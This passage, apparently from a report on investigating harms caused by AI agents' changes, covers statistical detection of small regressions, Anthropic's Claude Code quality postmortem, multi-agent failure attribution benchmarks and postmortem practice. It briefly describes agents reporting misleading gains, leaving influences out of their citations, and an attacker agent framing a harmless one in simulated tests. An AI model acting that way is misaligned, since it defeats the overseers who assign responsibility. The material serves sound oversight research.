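An update installed in July 2026 was between 104 and 134 days old on 12 November. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the update's records at least ten weeks before the outage. The shop's delay was twelve days, so under the same policy its investigators would have had 18 days left to find their records. Discovery can also be slow. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police after 72 days, and it was able to find a January break-in in August only because it still had the transcript.

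Programmers tend to keep the history of their code indefinitely, so an investigator could still find the edit and the account that submitted it. The transcript and the detailed telemetry are more likely to be gone. If the telemetry from before the change is gone, the investigator has no record of how the system behaved without the defect to compare with.

It would therefore be better to keep the transcript of any run that changed a system until some months after the change is no longer in use, rather than for a fixed number of days. If the shop makes 25 changes a day and each transcript takes up a megabyte, a year of transcripts comes to about nine gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A year of traces would take far more space, but daily totals of requests, errors and retries are small enough to keep for years, and they would show how the database behaved before the agent raised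 the limit.

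## How can a small effect be told from ordinary variation?

Daily totals of requests and errors can also reveal harms too small to cause an incident. Suppose an agent edits the shop's inventory client again, and the share of stock checks that fail rises from 1.00% to 1.05%, or one extra failure in every 2,000 checks. No alarm goes off, and the rate may vary that much from day to day anyway. To attribute the rise to the edit, the shop has to estimate what the rate would have been without the edit and how much it could have changed by chance alone.

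Small harms are worth finding because they add up. One large platform at Meta has about 800 regressions (changes that make software slower or more expensive to run) a year. Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* that about a tenth of these raise processor use by only 0.005% to 0.01%. If left unfixed, these small regressions would together have wasted around 4,000 servers.

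### Leaving part of the system unchanged

The most direct way to estimate what would have happened without a change is to withhold it from some of the traffic. In a staged release, the operator first gives the new version to a small group of requests or customers, called the canary, and compares it with the rest, called the control. In its simplest form:

effect = average in the changed group − average in the unchanged group

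This comparison assumes that the two groups would have had the same average without the change. Assigning customers at random makes that true, apart from chance differences. The comparison also assumes that the change doesn't affect the unchanged group, which is often false in connected systems.

The operator has to record results separately for each version. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty release fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. This makes the error rate for the whole service about 1%, which can easily pass for ordinary errors, but charting each version separately makes the fault obvious. An average can also stay the same while the slowest requests get much slower. For this reason, in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) compare the whole spread of values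 at Netflix, where they work.

In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen recommend staged release as a safeguard now that AI is writing more code. They report that their company, CloudKitchens, uses it for over 80% of its service releases. But a canary reveals only harms that occur while it is running, so the shop's retry change would have passed on any quiet day.

### How many requests a test needs

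A test can raise an alarm about a harmless change, or it can miss a harmful one. Engineers commonly accept a 5% chance of an alarm when the change does nothing. They also ask for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a harm of a chosen size if it exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two AI models. For two separate groups of requests with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it becomes:

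*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *n* is the number of requests in each group. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%.

| Rise in the error rate | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.00% to 2.00% | 2,300 |
| 1.00% to 1.10% | 163,000 |
| 1.00% to 1.05% | 637,000 |
| 1.00% to 1.025% | 2,500,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many requests. If the shop handles 100,000 stock checks a day and splits them evenly between the old and new versions, it needs 13 days to detect the rise to 1.05%. If it cautiously gives the new version only 5% of the traffic, it needs about 69 days.

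The shop can also use the amount of data it already has and solve the formula for the difference. This gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest change the shop can reliably distinguish from chance with that much data. After one day of an even split, it is a rise from 1.00% to about 1.18%. A one-day test will often miss smaller harms, whether accidental or deliberate.

All these numbers are correct only if requests fail independently. If the database stalls for a second, fifty stock checks may fail together, and those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. Miller measured this problem in AI tests with several questions about the same passage of text. In one test, the correct margin of error was about three times the margin calculated by treating the questions as independent. The number of requests needed grows with the square of that ratio, so clustering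 this strong would raise it from 637,000 to about 5.7 million.

Checking the data repeatedly also causes false alarms, because the 5% applies to a single look and every further look gives a random fluctuation another chance to cross the threshold. Lindon and colleagues saw developers at Netflix do this in the hope of catching problems early. They recommend a sequential test, whose limits are wide enough to keep the false alarm rate fixed however often anyone looks. In one trial, the test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that kept some videos from starting, whereas the older method would have needed at least 30 minutes. But by their formulas, the limits at a million observations are about twice as wide as for a single look, so the same precision takes about four times as much data. Sequential tests are therefore better suited to large, urgent harms than to a rise of 0.05 points.

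Testing many measurements at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen. Even with twelve independent measurements, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless release has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

An operator can often gain more by measuring closer to the change than by collecting more data. In Wang and colleagues' example, a rise of 0.005% in a service's total processor use is barely visible. But if it comes from one function that accounts for 0.1% of the total, that function's use has risen by 5%. Such narrow measurements can mislead, because programmers often move work from one function to another without adding any. Such moves explained 34% of the apparent regressions in single functions at Meta, so Meta's system also checks the code that calls the function. For the shop's agent, the equivalent would be to measure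 the number of retries per stock check.

### When the groups differ from the start

Sometimes nobody chose the groups at random. Suppose the agent changed the inventory client for the shop's website but not for its phone app. The two have different customers and may never have been equally fast. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing how much each group changed:

effect = (changed group after − before) − (unchanged group after − before)

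Suppose the website's latency rises from 200 to 230 ms and the app's rises from 200 to 218 ms. The estimated effect is 30 − 18 = 12 ms.

The formula depends on parallel trends. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines this as both groups moving by the same amount, on average, if the change had not happened. The groups can start at different levels. Anything that affects both equally, such as a busier season, cancels out even if nobody measured it.

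Economists use the method to study new laws. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) describes a famous study by Card and Krueger. After New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, they compared the change in fast-food employment there with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania. *Life Sequence Transformer* also notes that researchers rarely validate the parallel-trends assumption and often argue about it.

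Engineers tend to send an agent where something is already going wrong, which is a reason to doubt that the website and the app would have changed alike without it. If the website's latency had been climbing for weeks, it would probably have kept climbing, and the formula would attribute that rise to the agent. If the website had just had an unusually bad week, it would probably have improved by itself, and the formula would credit the agent with the improvement. The shop should at least check whether the website and the app moved together in the months before the change.

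### When the change harms the comparison group too

The subtraction also removes any harm that the change did to the comparison group. Suppose the website's extra retries slowed the database it shares with the app, and this caused 8 ms of the app's 18 ms rise. Without the agent's change, the app would have slowed by only 10 ms, so the true effect on the website is 30 − 10 = 20 ms, and the estimate of 12 ms is 40% too low. The estimate also leaves out the 8 ms delay to the app's customers.

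Statisticians call this interference. It is the central difficulty in connected systems, because the services a change is most likely to harm often look like a natural comparison group. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the total effect from both the spillover (8 ms here) and the difference between the two groups (12 ms). The total effect compares a system where everyone has the change with one where nobody has it. At the shop, it could exceed 20 ms, because the app would add retries of its own if everyone had the change.

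In one laboratory test, ten applications shared a network link, and each used either one or two connections. Whatever the mix, applications with two connections got twice the speed of those with one. But a second connection doesn't increase the link's capacity. When all ten applications used two, each got the same speed as when all ten used one, and the share of data they had to resend tripled. An agent asked to speed up one service could run such a test honestly and report that it had doubled the speed.

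The shop's retry change might look good in the same way. On a busy evening, clients with a retry limit of five would complete more of their stock checks than clients with a limit of two, partly because their retries delayed everyone else's checks. A staged release could then make the harm to the comparison group look like a benefit of the change.

Interference can also make a helpful change look harmful. In 2020 Netflix reduced the data rate of its videos to relieve the internet during the pandemic. When it tested this on part of the traffic over a congested link, the reduced videos seemed to download 5% more slowly. Spang and colleagues then found two nearly identical links to one internet provider, both congested at peak hours. For five days, Netflix reduced the data rate of 95% of the videos on one link and 5% on the other. Comparing the links showed that the reduction had raised download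 speeds by 12%. It had also sped up the unreduced videos on the mostly reduced link by 16%. The comparison within each link did not show these gains because both kinds of video waited in the same queue.

Few operators can copy that experiment. Netflix has thousands of such links, and only these two were suitable. A more practical check is to raise the share of changed clients in steps and watch the unchanged ones. If the app slows each time the website gets more of the new clients, the app can't serve as an unaffected comparison. Google also advises comparing both groups with a fixed target, because both can get worse together.

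### Switching the change on and off

Operators can also avoid interference between groups by switching the whole system at once. In a switchback experiment, everything runs with the change during some periods and without it during others, preferably chosen at random:

effect = average over the "on" periods − average over the "off" periods

*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the idea to studies of how diet affects the milk yield of dairy cows. In a switchback experiment at the shop, the website and the app would both get the new client on the same days. The measured effect would then include the slower database, because no unchanged group would be slowed by it at the same time.

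The design relies on one period not affecting the next. But a queue that builds up while the change is on may take ten minutes to clear after it goes off. The "off" period then looks slow, so the estimated effect is too small. Hu and Wager show that in a standard switchback this carryover makes the error shrink with the cube root of the experiment's length instead of the square root. Halving the error then takes an experiment eight times as long, rather than four times. Discarding the data from the first part of every period almost solves the problem if the effects fade.

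The mathematics behind this on/off test excludes effects that accumulate or persist, but some of the worst harms do accumulate or persist. If retries trap the database in a metastable overload during an "on" period, it stays slow after the change is switched off, and the test attributes that slowness to the old version. Records deleted by the change also stay missing after it is switched off.

The method also yields less evidence than the amount of data suggests, because, as *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out, there can be many observations but few independent assignments. Suppose the shop runs the change on three days out of six. There are 20 ways to choose the three days, so even if they turn out to be the three slowest, a harmless change would produce that result one time in 20, however many requests the shop receives each day.

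Shorter periods give more assignments but leave less time for carryover to fade. Spang and colleagues suggest one-day periods as a cautious starting point for networks. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) says the design may be unsuitable where carryover is large, switching is costly or the system changes rapidly. A shop that makes 25 other changes a day probably counts as a rapidly changing system.

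### When only the past is left to compare with

Many changes reach everyone on the same day, which leaves only the system's own history for comparison. An interrupted time series extends the earlier trend past the date of the change:

effect = average after the change − average that the earlier trend predicts

Suppose payments latency was 200 ms when an agent's change went live, and had been rising by 1 ms a week as the shop grew. Four weeks later it is 212 ms. The trend alone would have raised it to 204 ms, so the estimated effect of the change is 8 ms, not 12 ms.

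A before-and-after comparison is valid only if the earlier trend would have continued and nothing else happened around the same time. Both conditions are doubtful in a busy system. When Spang and colleagues tried this comparison on days when Netflix had changed nothing, they found false effects in most of their measurements, probably because people watch more at weekends or at different hours. Wang and colleagues report that at Meta, a typical algorithm for detecting sudden changes would have a false positive rate of 99.7%. Server failures, maintenance and bursts of traffic trigger it, so Meta's system also checks whether each anomaly goes away by itself.

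A slow drift may not have a clear starting date at all. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses from day to day until the total is too large to be chance:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − target − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is today's measurement, *S*ₜ₋₁ is yesterday's total, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the rise one wants to detect. The max keeps the total from falling below zero, so good days can't build up credit against later bad ones. To watch for a rise from 1.00% to 1.05%, the shop would set the target at 1.00 and *k* at 0.025, and might raise an alarm when the total passes 0.15:

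| Day | Error rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.98% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.06% | 0.035 |
| 4 | 1.04% | 0.050 |
| 5 | 1.08% | 0.105 |
| 6 | 1.05% | 0.130 |
| 7 | 1.07% | 0.175 |

The alarm goes off on day 7, although a single-day alarm set at 1.10% would not have gone off at any point that week. The total was last at zero on day 2, which suggests that the rise began around day 3, so the engineers should look first at changes that went live around then.

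The chart assumes that the target remains correct and that one day's error doesn't affect the next. A growing shop has to update the target from time to time, but if it recalculates the target every week from recent data, a slow enough drift becomes part of the target and the total never rises.

### Three changes that looked like one decline

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. People's changes to the product caused this decline, not an agent's actions, so the case is useful here only for the detection problem. The postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, names three unrelated changes:

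| Change | In effect | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model thinks | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

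Anthropic lowered the default thinking level from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, so that the session would resume faster. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answers, because the new Opus 4.7 tended to write too much.

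What a user noticed therefore depended on the date, the model and the user's habits. Some users had two of the problems at once in late March, and others had none. Anthropic said the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Simply checking whether undoing one change ended the problems would have misled investigators, because restoring the thinking default on 7 April did not fix the forgetful sessions. One useful comparison was with developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. They were unaffected, which suggested that the problem was in the product around the models rather than in the models themselves.

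The tests failed for a different reason each time. They did detect the first change, showing slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but users disagreed.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) reports, in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that he had 11 of them open, and he estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in fresh ones.

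An overall average would have diluted this kind of harm. Suppose one session in ten has been idle, and a bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 15%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%, and detecting that takes about 58,000 sessions in each group. A tester who looked only at idle sessions would need about 680 in each group, which would turn up among some 6,800 sessions of all kinds, but the tester would first have to suspect that idleness mattered.

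Anthropic tested the instruction to write briefly for weeks internally and saw no drop in any of the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, staff used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed that the instruction had caused a 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took it out.

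This controlled comparison uses two versions that differ by a single line. It is also a but-for test, which checks whether the harm goes away when the line is removed, so it would have shown no effect if another line had also been enough on its own to cut Claude's reasoning short. The postmortem attributes the harm to the instruction combined with other prompt changes, so the 3% is the line's effect in that particular prompt.

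A drop of 3% is also close to what chance can produce. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 runs of AI agents on a set of programming tasks and finds that a score based on one run per task can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run chosen. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, reliably detecting a difference of three points takes about 969 independent questions. In another of his examples, each model answers 198 questions once, and the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is 13.2 points. Answering every question ten times lowers that only to 7.5.

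Anthropic doesn't state how many questions or runs produced the 3% drop, and it mentions the drop in only one of several evaluations. Finding it in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing one line also took little effort, so Anthropic was right to act without waiting for stronger evidence.

Anthropic began looking into users' reports in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It credits the solution to people who sent reports from within the program or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. A reproducible example is far more useful than another complaint because an engineer can run it with and without a suspected change and doesn't need thousands of cases.

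Some users also measured the decline themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ notes that her findings closely fit the three causes, although the postmortem doesn't confirm every finding. Her audit was better evidence than an impression, but it could not separate the effects of three overlapping changes without comparing users who had been exposed to different ones.

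Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly, and it wants more of its staff to use exactly the public version. It also plans to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. Users who haven't yet received the change would then serve as a comparison group, which Anthropic lacked in the spring.

User complaints will help less where agents work unattended. One user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline until "3 tasks downstream". An operator of such a pipeline would need another signal, such as a daily count of how often later steps reject or redo the agent's work.

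## When many agents act, which one is responsible?

A rising count of rejected work shows that something in a pipeline is going wrong, but it doesn't identify the agent that started the problem. Suppose the online shop has a team of agents reorder its stock. At step 2, a sales agent reads last year's figures instead of this year's. At step 5, a planning agent uses those figures to calculate an order, and at step 8 a purchasing agent buys 4,000 umbrellas instead of 400. The mistake becomes visible only at step 8, even though the purchasing agent did what it was asked.

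### Naming the agent and the step

Researchers call this problem failure attribution. A person or an AI model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced its first benchmark, Who&When. Under its definition, a step is a decisive error if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. Steps 2 and 5 both fit this definition, because the planning agent could have noticed the date on the figures at step 5. The benchmark counts only the earliest such step, so its answer would be the sales agent. That rule gives every transcript a single answer, but it doesn't show that the sales agent was more at fault than the planning agent.

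Who&When is a dataset of 184 transcripts of failed tasks from 127 teams of AI agents. Each transcript is labelled with the agent responsible for the failure and the step where the decisive mistake occurred. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the transcripts and were at first unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. In 2025, the best results for AI models were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

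Models have improved a lot since then. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, reported the best result so far on the part of Who&When with automatically generated teams. Their method turns the transcript into a graph. Each node summarises what an agent received and produced, and an arrow joins two nodes if the later one reused something relevant to the failure from the earlier one. A second agent then starts at a suspicious node and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if the original transcript confirms the link. In the shop's case, this agent would go from the order back to the plan, then to the sales figures.

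With Claude Opus 5, this method found the exact step in 55.2% of the transcripts, compared with 46.4% when the same model simply read the transcript. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) reports 15.9% for GPT-4o, an older model, in a similar test. Most of the progress therefore probably comes from better models, not the graph. The graph helped a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, more, raising its accuracy from 10.8% to 40.5% for failures at the fifth step or later.

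Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the right answer in 84% of cases. That is a wide margin for these transcripts, which average only 8.7 steps, according to Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*. A window of three steps on either side can cover seven of them.

The exact step is much harder to find in longer transcripts. On the other part of Who&When, where transcripts average 51.6 steps, the graph method found it in 29.3% of cases, and Liao and colleagues later reached 32.8%. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, with the decisive error a median of 48 steps before the end. The paper's method found that error in 24.1% of cases. In November, Luo and colleagues found it in 23.6% of the same runs and came within five steps in 36.2%. That accuracy can help an operator decide where to start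 reading, but it doesn't justify retraining or switching off an agent.

### Re-running a transcript with one step changed

A model that only reads a transcript has to guess what would have happened if a step had been different. An operator can test the guess by running the agents again:

1. Restore the files, databases and messages to their state just before step 2.
2. Replace the sales agent's action with one that reads this year's figures.
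3. Let the agents continue from there and make new decisions at every later step.
4. Repeat this many times, then do the same with the original step 2 left in place.

Repetition matters because models vary between runs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that a hosted model can give different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding varies slightly with the number of requests the server handles together. Suppose the planning agent sometimes notices the old date, so that the shop's team orders the right number in 30% of re-runs even with the original step 2. One successful re-run after a correction would then be weak evidence that the correction made the difference, since the team might have ordered the right number anyway.

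*CausalFlow* (2026) tries several corrections of each step and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. If the shop did this with three corrections per step, a step that had nothing to do with the failure would still have a 66% chance of being held responsible. It is safer to compare success rates with and without a correction. If the team succeeds in 19 of 20 re-runs with the correction and 6 of 20 without it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

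Shah's method has the same model take the step again, without supplying a correction, and measures how much the outcomes change. But redoing a step also redoes every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a redo still makes a measurable difference. In the umbrella case that would probably be step 5, where the planning agent sometimes catches the error, so the planning agent is responsible under this rule and the sales agent is responsible under Who&When's. The shop can use Who&When's rule to find where the error entered and fix the source of the bad figures, and Shah's to find the last step where adding a check could have worked.

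By the time of the re-run, the supplier may also have raised its prices or run out of umbrellas. And the purchasing agent must not place a second real order. The shop can instead give the agents answers recorded during the first run, but it has no recorded answer to a question that no agent asked then. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and demonstrates the method with imitation tools.

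Even a closed test environment can be hard to restore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script instead of an AI model. When the environment's tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored copies behaved differently from the original run. When the failure rate was 20%, 20 copies did. The saves had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Copies made from the same save agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Once the saves included the position, every copy matched the original.

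The differences never changed the final score in this experiment, but they might if a real model were making the decisions. An operator should therefore check that a re-run with no changes behaves like the original before trusting a re-run with a changed step. Even then, a better outcome shows only that the step matters in the restored environment, not what the agents would have done in the original run.

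### Failures with no decisive step

Re-running has also cast doubt on the labels that benchmarks use. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent 15,576 times from many points in 47 of its own failed runs to estimate its chance of success at each point. Four AI judges had separately read the transcripts and marked the first mistake.

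For 66% of the judges' labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two newest judges also reported a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs, so an operator who asks such a model where an agent went wrong will usually get an answer even if nothing went wrong.

In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half the loss or more. When the loss is spread over several small drops, it is hard to identify one decisive step even by re-running the agent. In simulations based on the measured runs, a procedure that used 276 restarts per failure found the exact step only 28% of the time. It was much better at finding a point after which the agent had almost no chance of success, which is enough to decide when to stop a run and start again. These were single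 agents using fairly small models, and a team of agents has more places for an error to build up.

Some failures are failures to act. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) checked every step of 596 failed runs by customer-service agents. An agent had taken an action that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up early. By convention, such a run is labeled as failing at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. On their data, always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time, even without reading the run, so a high score on such a benchmark may be weak evidence that a method works.

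As with faults in services, researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 runs that succeeded until researchers inserted one error into each. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this benchmark that help predict the label. It also found that, on another benchmark, a simple classifier reading one turn at a time beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but lost to it on natural ones. Inserted errors therefore seem to stand out more than natural ones.

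### Making agents cite what they act on

Much of this difficulty comes from working out afterwards which message influenced which action. In Du and Chen's system, Audita, every agent has to record this as it works. Each message contains the signature of the agent that wrote it, its intended effect and a list of the earlier messages that agent acted on. The purchasing agent's order would cite the planning agent's quantity, which would cite the sales agent's figures.

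After an incident, Audita follows the citations back from the harm and ignores any message with an invalid signature. It then drops commands whose intended effect never happened, to handle preemption. It grades the remaining messages with Halpern's definition of a cause and re-runs the incident without each suspected cause. It separately checks whether each agent broke a rule that applied to it.

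Du and Chen tested Audita on CulpaBench, their own benchmark of simulated robot accidents with causal structures based on 42 public accident records. They measured error by adding up the differences between each agent's reported and true responsibility. Audita's error was zero on all five kinds of accident in the main test, including accidents with two sufficient causes and accidents caused by a missing command. The best AI judge's error averaged 0.303. In 300 accidents where nobody was responsible, Audita assigned no responsibility, while the AI judges named someone every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none".

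The perfect score shows that the program applies its definition correctly, but not that the definition is right, because the benchmark's true answers rest on the same account of responsibility. The simulations also met Audita's assumptions about complete records and exact re-runs. In a messier test on teams of language models solving maths problems, Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for an AI judge and 0.223 for a method based on Shapley values. On the old Who&When transcripts, which nobody can re-run, a reduced version named the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, about as well as ordinary judges.

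Citations may also be incomplete, since a model may leave out a message that influenced it. To measure the effect of unrecorded influence, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record. Audita failed to attribute some of the responsibility (0.157 on their scale) but did not assign it to the wrong agents.

An agent can also exploit an accurate record to implicate another agent. In 600 simulated incidents, an attacker sent a harmful command only when another agent's harmless message was present, and cited that message. This made the harmless message a real but-for cause of the accident. Audita identified the attacker and reported the message's author as involved but not culpable, because the author had broken no rule.

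### Eleven calls at once

Everything so far assumes that some agents contributed more than others. Suppose instead that a service fails if six or more agents call it at once, and eleven do. Stopping any one of them still leaves ten calls, so no agent passes the but-for test. There are two common ways to quantify each agent's contribution to such diffuse causation.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which Audita uses, depends on how far an agent was from being decisive:

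degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's own action made the difference. If five of the other agents had held back, six would have called, and any one of those six could have prevented the failure by holding back too. So *k* is 5 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

The Shapley value, which can also divide blame among slow services, gives each agent its average blame over every order in which the eleven calls could arrive. The service fails at the sixth call, so in each order the sixth caller gets all the blame. Each agent is sixth in 1/11 of the orders, so its share is 1/11.

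| Measure | Each agent | Total | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | Whether to stop this agent alone |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 11/6 | How many agents to hold back |
| Shapley value | 1/11 | 1 | How to divide the cost |

The degree of responsibility is useful for prevention because it shows how many agents the operator would have had to stop. A degree of 1/6 means six agents. If only seven agents had called, each would have had a degree of 1/2, and stopping two would have been enough. But the degrees need not add up to 1, so they can't be used to divide the cost of the failure. If the failure cost $11,000 and each agent's owner paid a sixth, the service would collect about $20,000. With Shapley values, each owner would pay $1,000, for a total of $11,000.

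To decide whether its agent should make the call next time, an owner needs to know the chance that the call will be decisive, which neither number measures. If each of the other ten agents calls with a probability of one half, there is about a 25% chance that exactly five of them call, in which case holding back would prevent a failure. If the owner expects all ten to call, holding back achieves nothing, and only a rule that binds everyone will help.

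The answer also depends on whether one counts agents or companies. Suppose one company owns six of the eleven agents and five other companies own one each. The large company's Shapley share is 6/11 if each agent is counted separately. It is 1 if each company is counted as a unit, because the large company's six calls are enough to bring the service down and the other five together are not. Stopping all of that company's agents would have prevented the failure, so the company passes the but-for test although none of its agents does individually. An investigator who can see only individual agents, or only a shared account, may therefore miss that the company was a but-for cause.

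Exact calculations quickly become impractical as groups grow. Du and Chen found that Audita could handle about eight candidate causes in one second and that each further candidate doubled the time, so thirty would take around seven weeks. This is a problem when agents send different amounts of traffic at different times. When they are all alike, as here, the formulas give the answer at once. Audita also needs a definite moment at which the harm occurs, such as a service failing at the sixth call. A service that gets slightly slower every week has no such moment, and Du and Chen leave such cumulative harms out of scope.

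### When the traffic comes from many operators

If one company owns all eleven agents, it can limit them. But Reid and colleagues point out that failures can also emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. If the agents have different owners, each owner sees only its own modest traffic, and only the service's operator sees the total.

Wikipedia has had this problem with crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk and are mostly much simpler than agents. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his page on English Wikipedia received more than 2.8 million views in a day, and many people watched a video of a 1980 debate. Network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of the site's internet connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

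The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described the incident in April 2025 in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*. It said it can normally handle such surges, but the bandwidth used for downloading images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because automated programs were collecting material for AI models. These crawlers had used up some of the spare capacity that the site keeps for busy days.

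The surge of readers was the trigger, and the crawlers were at most a contributing factor. Establishing whether the crawlers were also a but-for cause would require knowing how much of the traffic on the full connections came from them and whether the remaining traffic would have fit. Any single crawler was probably not decisive.

Counting requests would also be a poor way to divide the cost. Wikimedia found that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Readers tend to view the same popular pages, which nearby caches can supply with few resources. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages that have to come from the main data centres. Per page view, a bot was therefore more than three times as likely as a reader to cause a resource-intensive request. A fair division would have to be based on the load each operator's requests created.

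A service can protect itself without settling any of this. The one that fails at six simultaneous calls could admit five and make the other six wait, without identifying who sent them. It would need to identify the senders only to stop one operator from taking all five places.

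## How should a postmortem treat the part played by AI?

A service can limit its traffic without identifying who sent it, but after a serious failure its operators still have to work out what happened and write a postmortem. They base their repairs on it, and it is often the only account customers or regulators see.

At the shop, the engineers would first build a timeline from logs rather than memory. It would start with the agent's edit and cover the busy evening, the first slow payment, the first alarm and the recovery. If it started at the alarm, it would leave out the agent. They would then measure the impact, such as how many customers gave up and how much the shop lost in sales. Next they would list the contributing factors, including the higher retry limit, the evening's traffic, the shared database and tests that ran only on a quiet system. Finally, they would agree on repairs, such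 as capping total retries or reserving some of the database's capacity for payments, and give each one an owner and a deadline.

Many technology companies also have a rule against blaming individuals. A blameless postmortem still records who did what, but its writers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask what made the action look safe. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) that engineers who expect punishment leave out the details that investigators need.

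This argument applies to the engineer who gave the agent its task and the colleague who approved the edit, though not to the agent itself, which has no job to lose. Those two people may find it convenient to blame the agent for everything, and then nobody learns why the edit passed review. Asking what made the action look safe is just as useful when an agent took it, and the transcript may show this more fully than a person's memory would.

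### Does a complex failure have a root cause?

Many postmortem templates ask for a root cause. A common way to find one is the "five whys", a method from Toyota's factories. For example, payments slowed because the database was overloaded, the database was overloaded because of retries, and there were so many retries because an AI agent had raised the retry limit from two to five. The agent raised the limit because its task was to stop timeouts, and nobody noticed the danger because the tests ran on a lightly loaded system. The method takes engineers past the first symptom to something they can repair.

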